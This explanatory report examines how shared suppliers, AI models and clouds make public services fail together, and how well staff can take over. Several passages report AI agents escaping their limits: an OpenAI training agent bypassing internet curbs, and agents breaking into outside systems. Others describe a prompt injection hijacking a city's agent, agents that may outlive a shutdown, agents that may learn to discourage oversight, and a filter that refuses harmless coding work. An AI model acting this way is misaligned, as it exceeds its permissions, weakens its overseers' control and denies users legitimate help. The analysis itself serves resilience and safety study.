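In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries in Australia's national electricity market, where they can change their bids every five minutes. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, controlled two thirds of the battery capacity whose software he could identify. To find when owners had passed up profitable sales, he estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth to its owner, then recalculated which bids the market would have accepted, and at what price, if the battery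 had bid differently.

During the evening peak, batteries passed up sales that would have reduced the profits of batteries owned by rival companies but using the same software. This happened only where one software provider accounted for more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding close to the market price. Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 comparison groups of batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well.

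He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national electricity market but could grow as companies add batteries. The estimate assumes that everyone else's bids would have stayed the same. The study doesn't show that either provider designed its software to protect rivals' profits. Sharing a supplier can make services fail together, but here it seems to have raised prices while the software worked normally.

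In July 2025, Australia began publishing more information about how much energy the batteries held. This helped the batteries save power for when it was scarce, but it also made the bids of those with the same software more alike. A limit on each software provider's market share might address the problem more directly, but nobody has tested one. Competition authorities would also have to count software providers, because an ordinary ownership check would treat batteries that share software as independent competitors.

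## How could one fault or one supplier's decision stop many services at once?

The Australian batteries that share bidding software seem to raise prices slightly while the software works. If it failed, they would all lose it at once. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Faults in ordinary software have already disrupted many public services at the same time. In 2026 a government order cut off all customers' access to a new AI model, though there is no evidence that this stopped any public service.

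### Ten services, one supplier

Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail is

Pr(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* services out of ten. Adding the results for *k* = 5 to 10 gives about 2 in 100 million. Now suppose that all ten run on one supplier's system, which has a 1% chance of failing and takes all of them down with it. The chance that five or more fail together is then 1%, roughly 400,000 times as high.

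The average number of failures is 0.1 a month whether the ten services fail independently or share a supplier, so a report on average downtime wouldn't distinguish the two. With a shared supplier, at least one service fails in only 1% of months, compared with almost 10% if the services are independent. A government with a shared supplier has a better than even chance of seeing no failures in five years.

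Most real services have some causes of failure in common, but not all. For example, they may buy from different companies that all rent computers from the same cloud provider.

| Arrangement | Average failures a month | Chance that five or more fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent services, 1% each | 0.1 | 0.000002% |
| The same, but one failure in ten has a common cause | 0.1 | About 0.1% |
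| One shared supplier that fails 1% of the time | 0.1 | 1% |
| Ten weaker independent services, 5% each | 0.5 | 0.006% |

The last row matters because a shared supplier may be more reliable than the systems it replaces. A large company can pay engineers to be on duty all night, which a small agency usually can't. Suppose ten agencies each run their own system, with an independent 5% chance of failing in any month. Moving to a shared supplier with a 1% chance would cut their average number of failures by four fifths, but it would make them about 150 times as likely to lose five or more services together. To avoid that increase, the supplier would have to fail no more than about once in 16,000 months.

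The move is clearly worthwhile if losing five services at once is no worse than losing them one at a time. It may do more harm than good if people rely on one service when another fails, like the family in the earlier example who needed emergency help when their housing payment was late.

### Would different AI models make different mistakes?

A shared model can also do harm without an outage, by making the same wrong decision everywhere. Suppose two offices can each grant emergency help, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the people who qualify, for unrelated reasons. Anyone rejected by one office can try the other, so only 1% get nothing. If both offices switch to a single model that wrongly rejects 5%, each makes half as many mistakes, but 5% now get nothing because both offices reject the same people.

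*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about selecting candidates, such as in hiring. A shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the method any one employer would otherwise use. When employers judge separately, one may spot a good candidate whom another missed, and a shared algorithm removes that chance.

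Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if employers have 90 jobs to fill, 90 people will get them, however the employers rank the candidates. A shared algorithm may change who misses out without changing how many people do. They add that one algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination than 90. They accept that several algorithms together can use more information than one, but say that a single system could in principle combine them all.

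The point about fixed numbers doesn't apply well to benefits, because an office can usually pay everyone who qualifies. In the example with two offices, the shared model therefore leaves more people with nothing. Hedden and Raghavan focus on hiring, and their argument doesn't cover outages.

Buying from several AI companies does not fully protect services from failing together, because the companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models in its largest dataset and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more. In another dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that bought one as a backup for the other would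 have gained almost no protection against those errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are less striking than they sound, because an error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

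Shared training data may explain part of the similarity. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more bad outcomes for the same people. For systems built on the same *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, the results were mixed and depended on how developers adapted the model.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that give different results for individual people. An agency could therefore look for an equally accurate backup that makes different mistakes, though it would have to test both models on its own cases. Incentives alone may not make models behave differently. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models played games that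 rewarded players for choosing differently. People adjusted their choices, but the models' choices stayed as similar as before.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other organisations. On 20 October 2025, an AWS fault in Northern Virginia disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including the British banks Lloyds and Halifax, according to *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025).

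AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to a fault in the automatic updating of DynamoDB's internet addresses. Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS runs three copies of the program that updates these addresses, in case one breaks down. That night one copy was unusually slow and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the set in use and left DynamoDB with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers fixed it by hand.

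AWS's engineers restored the database's addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's servers lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so the engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some machines. Automatic health checks later began removing working equipment from service, until the engineers switched that function off.

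In the UK, the outage affected the tax authority, the Home Office, the driver licensing agency and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. A minister listed them in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025) and estimated that AWS, Microsoft and Google together had about 60% of the cloud market. Another minister named the same four bodies in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Amazon Web Services*, 2025) and said the cost was not yet known. Neither said which of their services stopped or for how long.

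Some likely fallbacks failed along with the services they would have replaced. Amazon Connect, which organisations use to run telephone call centres, was disrupted by the same outage, and callers heard busy tones or error messages. An agency that planned to take claims by phone if its website failed could have lost both. Customers with a live copy of their DynamoDB data in another region could keep using that copy, but some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't log in anywhere in the world for an hour and a half because a login check ran through Virginia.

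The following week Microsoft's cloud also had an outage, which reportedly affected Heathrow Airport and the bank NatWest, among others, according to PublicTechnology. Having two suppliers helps only if each can replace the other. An agency that used AWS for its records and Microsoft for its logins might have gone down twice, while one that could run its service on either cloud would have got through both outages.

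### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024 by sending out a faulty file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one part of its software that was built to read 21 inputs and another that supplied only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because they allowed any value for the 21st input. The new file required a specific value there, so computers crashed when the software tried to read an input that didn't exist. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages, which would have let it spot the problem on a few computers first.

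CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. But computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of the computers running its software were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

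A fault that affects a small share of computers can disrupt many services. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, cites Microsoft's estimate that the failure hit less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the hospital services whose recovery was tracked, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The researchers scanned systems visible from the internet, so they may have missed failures inside the hospitals.

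During the outage, staff in Phoenix and Portland could still answer 911 calls and wrote down the details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls didn't get through, and the police gave out other phone numbers. Firefighters in Columbus, Ohio, couldn't receive dispatch information in their vehicles. The phone networks kept working, and without them the manual methods would have been of little use.

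AI agents run on the same clouds and the same kinds of computers that failed in the AWS and CrowdStrike outages, so an agent that never made a bad decision could still stop working in a similar outage. Neither outage was a failure of AI judgement, since AWS's fault was in conventional automation and CrowdStrike states that the faulty file was separate from its AI detection tools.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

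A supplier may also have to switch off a model that works. Anthropic, a US AI company, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to deny access to all foreign nationals, because Amazon researchers had found a way round some of the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company announced the same day that it was disabling the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality straight away, so Americans lost access too. Everyone also lost access to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few cybersecurity partners could use.

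Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could do everything the bypass exposed, though the company has an interest in saying so. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after it went offline. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

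In its accounts, Anthropic doesn't name any public body that lost a service. Few could have come to depend on a model that had been available for three days, and the company's older models kept working. An order covering all of the company's models would have been much harder for public bodies to cope with. The case shows that a public body in another country could lose a US model within hours because of a dispute it had no part in.

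The model also came back with a new filter from Anthropic, which blocks more harmless coding requests than before and passes blocked requests to an older model. An agency's agent could therefore become worse at some tasks even while the supplier was still providing the service.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 sounded broader but seems to have affected customers less. After an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). *Inference* means running a model after training. Without tools, a model can write an answer but can't look up a record, change a payment or send an email, so a ban on tool use would stop most of what an agent does.

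However, the reports on OpenAI's training pause don't show that it interrupted a public service. Business Standard describes an incident in OpenAI's own training and doesn't report that customers lost access. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) says that the company didn't specify which other models the pause covered or how long it would last. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers couldn't yet depend on an unreleased model.

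A government can also cut itself off from a supplier. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and some other agencies had six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge suspended the order while the case continued. There seems to be no published total for the cost of replacing Claude. The six-month period suggests that officials expected replacement to be difficult in some places, but it doesn't show that any agency would have been unable to work without Claude.

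### How an attack could spread through an agent

The damage from an attack on an AI agent depends largely on what other systems allow the agent to do. Suppose a city gives one agent access to its benefit records, payment system and staff email so that it can handle a case from start to finish. The agent also reads letters from the public, and one contains hidden instructions. If the agent treats these as coming from the city, the attacker may be able to misuse all three systems. The same letter would have given the attacker much less access if the city had used three agents, each limited to one system and unable to instruct the others.

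Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same foundation model can have the same vulnerabilities, so a letter that fools one city's agent might fool the agents of fifty others. An agent may also create other agents to do parts of its work. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had done this, so someone who shut down the first agent might leave others running.

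The September incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how long it can take to stop an agent, though it involved no outside attacker. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Business Standard reports that people stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In that time, an agent with access to a payment system could make thousands of wrong payments.

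Exame reports that OpenAI's agents have also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed the websites of two US agencies without authorisation. It doesn't report that either agency lost a service.

### Power grids and data centres need each other

The large data centres that run AI systems usually have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can run for a day or more, so they can keep working through a short blackout. The phone masts that connect people to them often have much less backup power.

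To restart a grid after a complete blackout, operators begin with a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. They then reconnect lines and customers in small steps, keeping supply and demand equal and staying in contact with power stations and substations throughout. If they could only do this with an AI tool in a distant data centre, they would need a working connection to restore the power, and they might need power to restore the connection. Few operators seem close to depending on AI in this way, because they use it mostly for forecasts and maintenance. Control centres also usually have their own generators and communication lines.

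On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. Voltage on the grid had risen too high, and power stations disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further. The blackout, in which AI played no known part, also disrupted ordinary communications. Operators took until early the next morning to restore most of the power.

Many phone masts ran on batteries for a few hours and then shut down, so communications got worse during the afternoon while engineers were still restarting the grid. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measured a fall in traffic of about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal within five hours. Part of the fall came from people whose home routers had no power, so the figures overstate how much of the network failed. Still, an operator or benefits office that needed a cloud-based AI system that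 evening might have been unable to reach it, even if the data centre was in another country and working normally.

Data centres can also disturb the grid. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's reliability standards, found that protective equipment at nearby data centres counted the dips and switched the centres to backup power after several in quick succession. Around 60 data centres disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously, removing about 1,500 MW of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

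Generation now exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. They kept the grid running, but reconnecting the data centres by hand took hours. The data centres belonged to several companies, but they disconnected together because their protective equipment reacted to the dips in the same way. This was therefore also a common-cause failure, and a list of owners would not have revealed the shared risk. As AI increases the size of data centres, a similar event could remove much more demand at once.

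### Can a failure pass back and forth between networks?

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional crisis in July 2028 in which AI agents spread a failure from one network to another. A cloud company has a minor fault, and its customers' agents automatically move their work to other clouds. Those clouds' agents mistake the surge for a cyberattack and restrict access. Companies then switch on their own servers, and agents at power utilities respond to the extra demand for electricity with rolling blackouts.

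The story is fiction, and its last step doesn't match current practice, because there is little sign that grid operators let AI agents make such decisions unsupervised. Its first step is more plausible, because automatic health checks worsened the real AWS outage by taking working equipment out of service.

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a mathematical model of such cascades in 2010. It pairs each station in one network, such as a power grid, with a station in another, such as a communications network. A station works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some power stations fail, their partners in the communications network fail too. This cuts off other communication stations, whose partners in the power grid then fail, and so on until no more stations are lost.

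Suppose the links within each network are random, each station has *k* links on average, and a share *p* of the power stations survives the initial fault. The share *S* that still works at the end satisfies

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

For a network that doesn't depend on another, the formula is the same but without the square. The table shows the results for *k* = 4.

| Power stations lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
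|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | Almost none |

A single network gets steadily worse as the initial damage grows. Two interdependent networks also decline gradually at first, but they collapse completely once the initial loss passes about 39%. An operator who had seen the system survive a 35% loss would have little warning that a 40% loss would make it collapse.

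Real grids can be weaker or stronger than the model. Electricity follows physical laws, so one failed line can overload another that is far away, even if both are still connected to the main grid. That can start a cascade after a loss much smaller than 39%. In the model, a station also fails as soon as its partner does, but a real substation may have batteries and staff who can operate it by hand.

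The model also leaves out the benefits of communication. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues compared it with more realistic simulations of a power grid and its communications network. In most of their simulations, connecting the grid and the network more closely made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the network to relieve overloaded lines before the failure spread. An AI tool that helped operators do this faster could make a cascade less likely, as long as the grid kept running when the tool failed.

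## Can people take over when the AI stops?

When an AI system fails at a power grid or benefits office, keeping the service running depends largely on whether people can do the work instead. They may find this harder than they expect, because they lose practice while the AI does the work. How much skill they lose is uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from pilots, plant operators and doctors, not caseworkers or grid staff.

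### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft, argues that automation can leave operators less prepared to take over when something goes wrong. Engineers mostly automate the routine parts of a job, because those are the parts they know how to automate. The operator then watches the machine and steps in when something unusual happens, but no longer gets the practice that routine work provided. Adjusting a process many times a shift teaches an operator how quickly it responds. After two years of only watching, an operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Bainbridge argues that operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so mainly when something has already gone wrong.

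Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they can still step in, but their successors never learned how. A good record in the early years is therefore weak evidence of how the next generation would cope.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise. Organisations have an incentive to spend less, since training for an outage seems wasted in any year without an outage. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, calls a similar problem the "automation conundrum". The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take control.

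People can fail to take over because they don't notice that the AI has failed, don't understand the situation, or lack the skill or staff to act. These obstacles need different remedies, since more training won't help an operator who doesn't know anything is wrong.

### Not noticing the failure

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

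Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may open the inlet valve a little further each hour and keep the level normal. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously".

AI agents often give no obvious sign that they have made a mistake. An agent that has misread a file can still produce a fluent, confident summary of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that users who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. In one study it cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

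Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and the agents may learn to produce reports that discourage careful checking. The work is a position paper with no new experiments. Much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers, including their own accounts of losing concentration, and is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

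### Not understanding the situation

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge writes that plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. In some versions of the power grid simulator Grid2Op, an overloaded line disconnects after ten minutes.

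Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this obstacle in a 1995 laboratory experiment, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The amount of help ranged from none to full automation. When the program failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these people had received information passively instead of using it to make decisions. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a long-practised skill, so it suggests that even a fully trained person can be slow to take over.

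Letting people keep some of the work might be a partial solution. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation for this reason. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley reports results for ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. People were slowest to recover from a failure when the system let them queue up tasks well in advance, which left them least involved in what was happening. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies of this question as somewhat mixed, so partial automation may not always keep people ready to take over.

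Endsley also describes a crash in which an experienced crew noticed a problem but took too long to understand it. In December 1995, the crew of an airliner approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer for a nearby radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, "R" meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took over a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what had happened. They still knew how to fly but had lost track of where they were, and they kept descending as they turned back towards Cali, apparently unaware of how close the mountains were. The crash killed 159 people.

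### Do people lose the skill itself?

The best-known recent field study of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marked possible growths on the screen. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

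The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced AI with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction of AI and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

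It isn't certain that AI caused the drop. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may have caused it instead. The patients also differed slightly between the two periods, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

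A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their results also showed no significant change after they stopped using it.

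The two studies may not contradict each other. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people stop using AI. The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian one left out small polyps, and the Polish one found no drop in advanced adenomas, so perhaps doctors who are used to AI mainly miss smaller growths.

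Even a temporary loss could matter in an outage. Staff whose AI system fails at noon were using it that morning, so their situation is more like the one in Poland. The Norwegian result is encouraging for an outage that lasts months, but it shows little about the first day.

Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is a more optimistic commentary on a Japanese study in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall over three years. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors also improve with experience, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

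### A benefits office with 50 caseworkers left

Even skilled caseworkers can't replace an AI system if there are too few of them. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 cases a day and a caseworker can decide 20. Without AI, the office needs 500 caseworkers. If it has kept only 50, they can decide 1,000 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 9,000 a day.

| Length of the outage | Cases waiting at the end |
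|---|---|
| One hour | About 1,100 |
| One working day | 9,000 |
| Five working days | 45,000 |
| 60 working days | 540,000 |

Delays continue well after the outage ends. If the AI system can process 12,000 cases a day, it can handle 2,000 old cases a day on top of the new ones. It would clear the backlog from a one-hour outage within a day, but it would need more than 22 working days to clear the backlog from a five-day outage.

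If the system never comes back, the office has to hire. Suppose it takes 60 working days to find and train 450 more people. By then 540,000 cases are waiting, and 500 caseworkers can only keep up with the new ones. With 600, the office could also clear 2,000 old cases a day and finish in another 270 working days, which is more than a year. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the original 50 decide 20 cases a day throughout, even though some of them would have to train the recruits.

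The office could limit the harm by dealing with urgent cases first. If one case in ten is urgent, there are 1,000 a day, as many as 50 caseworkers can decide. But caseworkers first have to find them, and if each check takes a minute, sorting 10,000 cases takes 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 caseworkers. The other 29 can decide 580 cases, so 420 urgent ones still have to wait. A simple form on which applicants can say they have no money for food could save much of the sorting time.

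### Why a right to overrule is not a fallback

The same office could truthfully say that its caseworkers are allowed to overrule any AI decision. But while the system is running, each of the 50 caseworkers is responsible for 200 cases a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Deciding a case by hand takes 24 minutes. If the caseworkers spent that long checking each case properly, they would get through 1,000 a day and leave the other 9,000 unchecked.

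A caseworker's right to overrule the AI is even less useful during an outage, because there is no decision to overrule. When the AI stops, the office has 10,000 undecided cases and staff whose job was to approve or reject the AI's answers. They may have the legal power to decide them all, but not the time, and they may no longer know how.

Bainbridge observes that a company automates decisions because the computer makes them better or faster than people, then asks a person to check them. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The long switching sequences of Baidu's grid agent are an example.

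### Ohio in 2003 and Ukraine in 2015

Two electricity failures show how much it matters whether staff know that a system has failed and can work without it. Neither involved AI.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the blackout that followed, established roughly this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
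|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarms stop, and nobody in the control room knows |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server that runs the alarms fails, followed by its backup |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major power lines sag into trees and disconnect |
| About 15:42 | An operator realises that the computer system isn't working properly |
| 16:05 | Another major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread quickly |
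| 16:13 | About 50 million people in the US and Canada have lost power |

For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. FirstEnergy's computer staff got an automatic message about the server failure and restarted the system, but they didn't tell the operators that the alarms had been down or check with them that the alarms worked again. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about lines that had disconnected, but the operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm the reports. The regional organisation that should have spotted the problem independently was having trouble with its own monitoring software.

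The operators could have prevented the blackout if they had understood the situation. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 would have stopped the failure from spreading. Ordering this didn't require unusual skill, but few operators would cut power to a city when their screens showed nothing wrong. By the time they suspected their equipment was faulty, they had less than 25 minutes to find out which lines were out of service and decide what to do. Some parts of the US didn't get power back for four days.

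On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the computer networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies openly used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, staff were locked out of the controls and watched a cursor move across the screen, opening breakers. The attackers also wiped computers, damaged the devices that passed commands to substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't get through.

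The companies gave up on remote control and sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They restored power to everyone within about six hours, although repairing the control systems took months. The breakers still had manual controls, and the companies had enough people who knew how to use them and could reach the substations by road. The rest of the national grid also still had power, so crews could reconnect one substation at a time without first restarting much of the grid, as operators had to do after the 2003 blackout.

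This last difference makes the recovery times an unfair comparison of the two workforces. Restoring power to 225,000 customers, which took the Ukrainian crews six hours, is also a much smaller task than restoring it to 50 million people. But the crews could not have done it if the breakers had worked only by computer, or if the companies had dismissed most of their field staff because remote control seemed to make them unnecessary.

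### Do these results apply to grid operators and caseworkers?

The research on monitoring probably applies well to grid operators. Bainbridge wrote about people who monitor continuous industrial processes, and she quotes a description of electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need human supervision. The 2003 blackout closely matches her argument. The evidence on skill loss is less relevant for now, because grid operators still do most switching themselves and so stay in practice. It would become more relevant if they began leaving switching to an AI agent.

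Caseworkers have more time than grid operators. A benefits claim doesn't change from second to second, so a caseworker can usually take an hour to understand the file. But a wrongly rejected claim is harder to notice than a power failure. In Michigan, many of the people wrongly accused of fraud never replied, and the agency treated the lack of a reply as proof.

The colonoscopy studies may understate how much skill caseworkers would lose. The doctors still handled the instrument, watched the screen and made the final judgement, while the AI only pointed things out. A caseworker whose office has automated whole decisions gets no such practice. The doctors' task also stayed the same, whereas benefit rules change, so a caseworker who returns after three years has to learn new law as well as recover old skills. On the other hand, a caseworker can look up a forgotten rule, while a doctor has to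 spot a small growth quickly on a moving image.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after study of grid operators or caseworkers. An agency could run one fairly cheaply by switching its AI off on some days, as the Polish clinics did.

### Haven't people always given up old skills?

People have safely lost many skills. Few office workers can do long division quickly, and hardly any city needs people who can drive a horse and cart. Society might also manage without people who can calculate a benefit by hand. Mitchell and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions, often several at a time and faster than they can follow. That is a good reason to expect supervision to remain difficult,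 but it doesn't show that every old skill is worth keeping.

Giving up a skill is safe if the new system is reliable enough. For the benefits office, reliability depends on how long outages last as well as how often they happen. Ten one-hour outages a year would cause a lot of irritation but no lasting backlog. A single five-day outage every ten years would mean much less downtime but would leave 45,000 people waiting.

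Losing a skill to a machine can also be safe if the machines fail separately. When one person's calculator breaks, a colleague has another, so it doesn't matter that neither can do long division. If every calculator in the country stopped on the same morning, many offices would be in trouble. Navigation at sea is closer to this second case, because so many ships use GPS. The US Naval Academy had stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars, but brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack GPS.

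Finally, a lost skill doesn't matter if recovery doesn't need it. Buildings used to employ people to operate their lifts, and almost nobody today could do that job. When a modern lift breaks down, people take the stairs and a technician repairs the machine. Similarly, no grid operator could act as fast as a protective relay, so engineers install a second relay as a backup.

A benefits office might be able to recover some of its work this way. If its AI system failed, it could repeat last month's payment to everyone already receiving benefits and correct the mistakes later. That would take a payment list and a bank connection, but very few caseworkers. Repeating payments wouldn't help someone who lost a job yesterday and has never claimed before, because somebody would have to know how to decide the new claim.

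## What keeps the dependence reversible, and what does the law require?

A benefits office can repeat last month's payments during an outage only if it can open the payment list without the AI system. It also helps if staff have tried the procedure before. Such preparations keep the dependence reversible, though any of them can fail when needed. The law requires far more preparation from power companies than from benefits offices.

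### Finding out how far reliance goes

A register of AI uses is the cheapest first step. US federal agencies publish one every year, and New York's utilities must now compile theirs. To help measure dependence, each entry would also need to include the number of cases staff could handle without the system, and the model and cloud company it relies on. A regulator could then see which offices would lose their systems at the same time if one model or cloud company failed. Attackers could use the same information to choose targets, which is a reason to keep some entries confidential.

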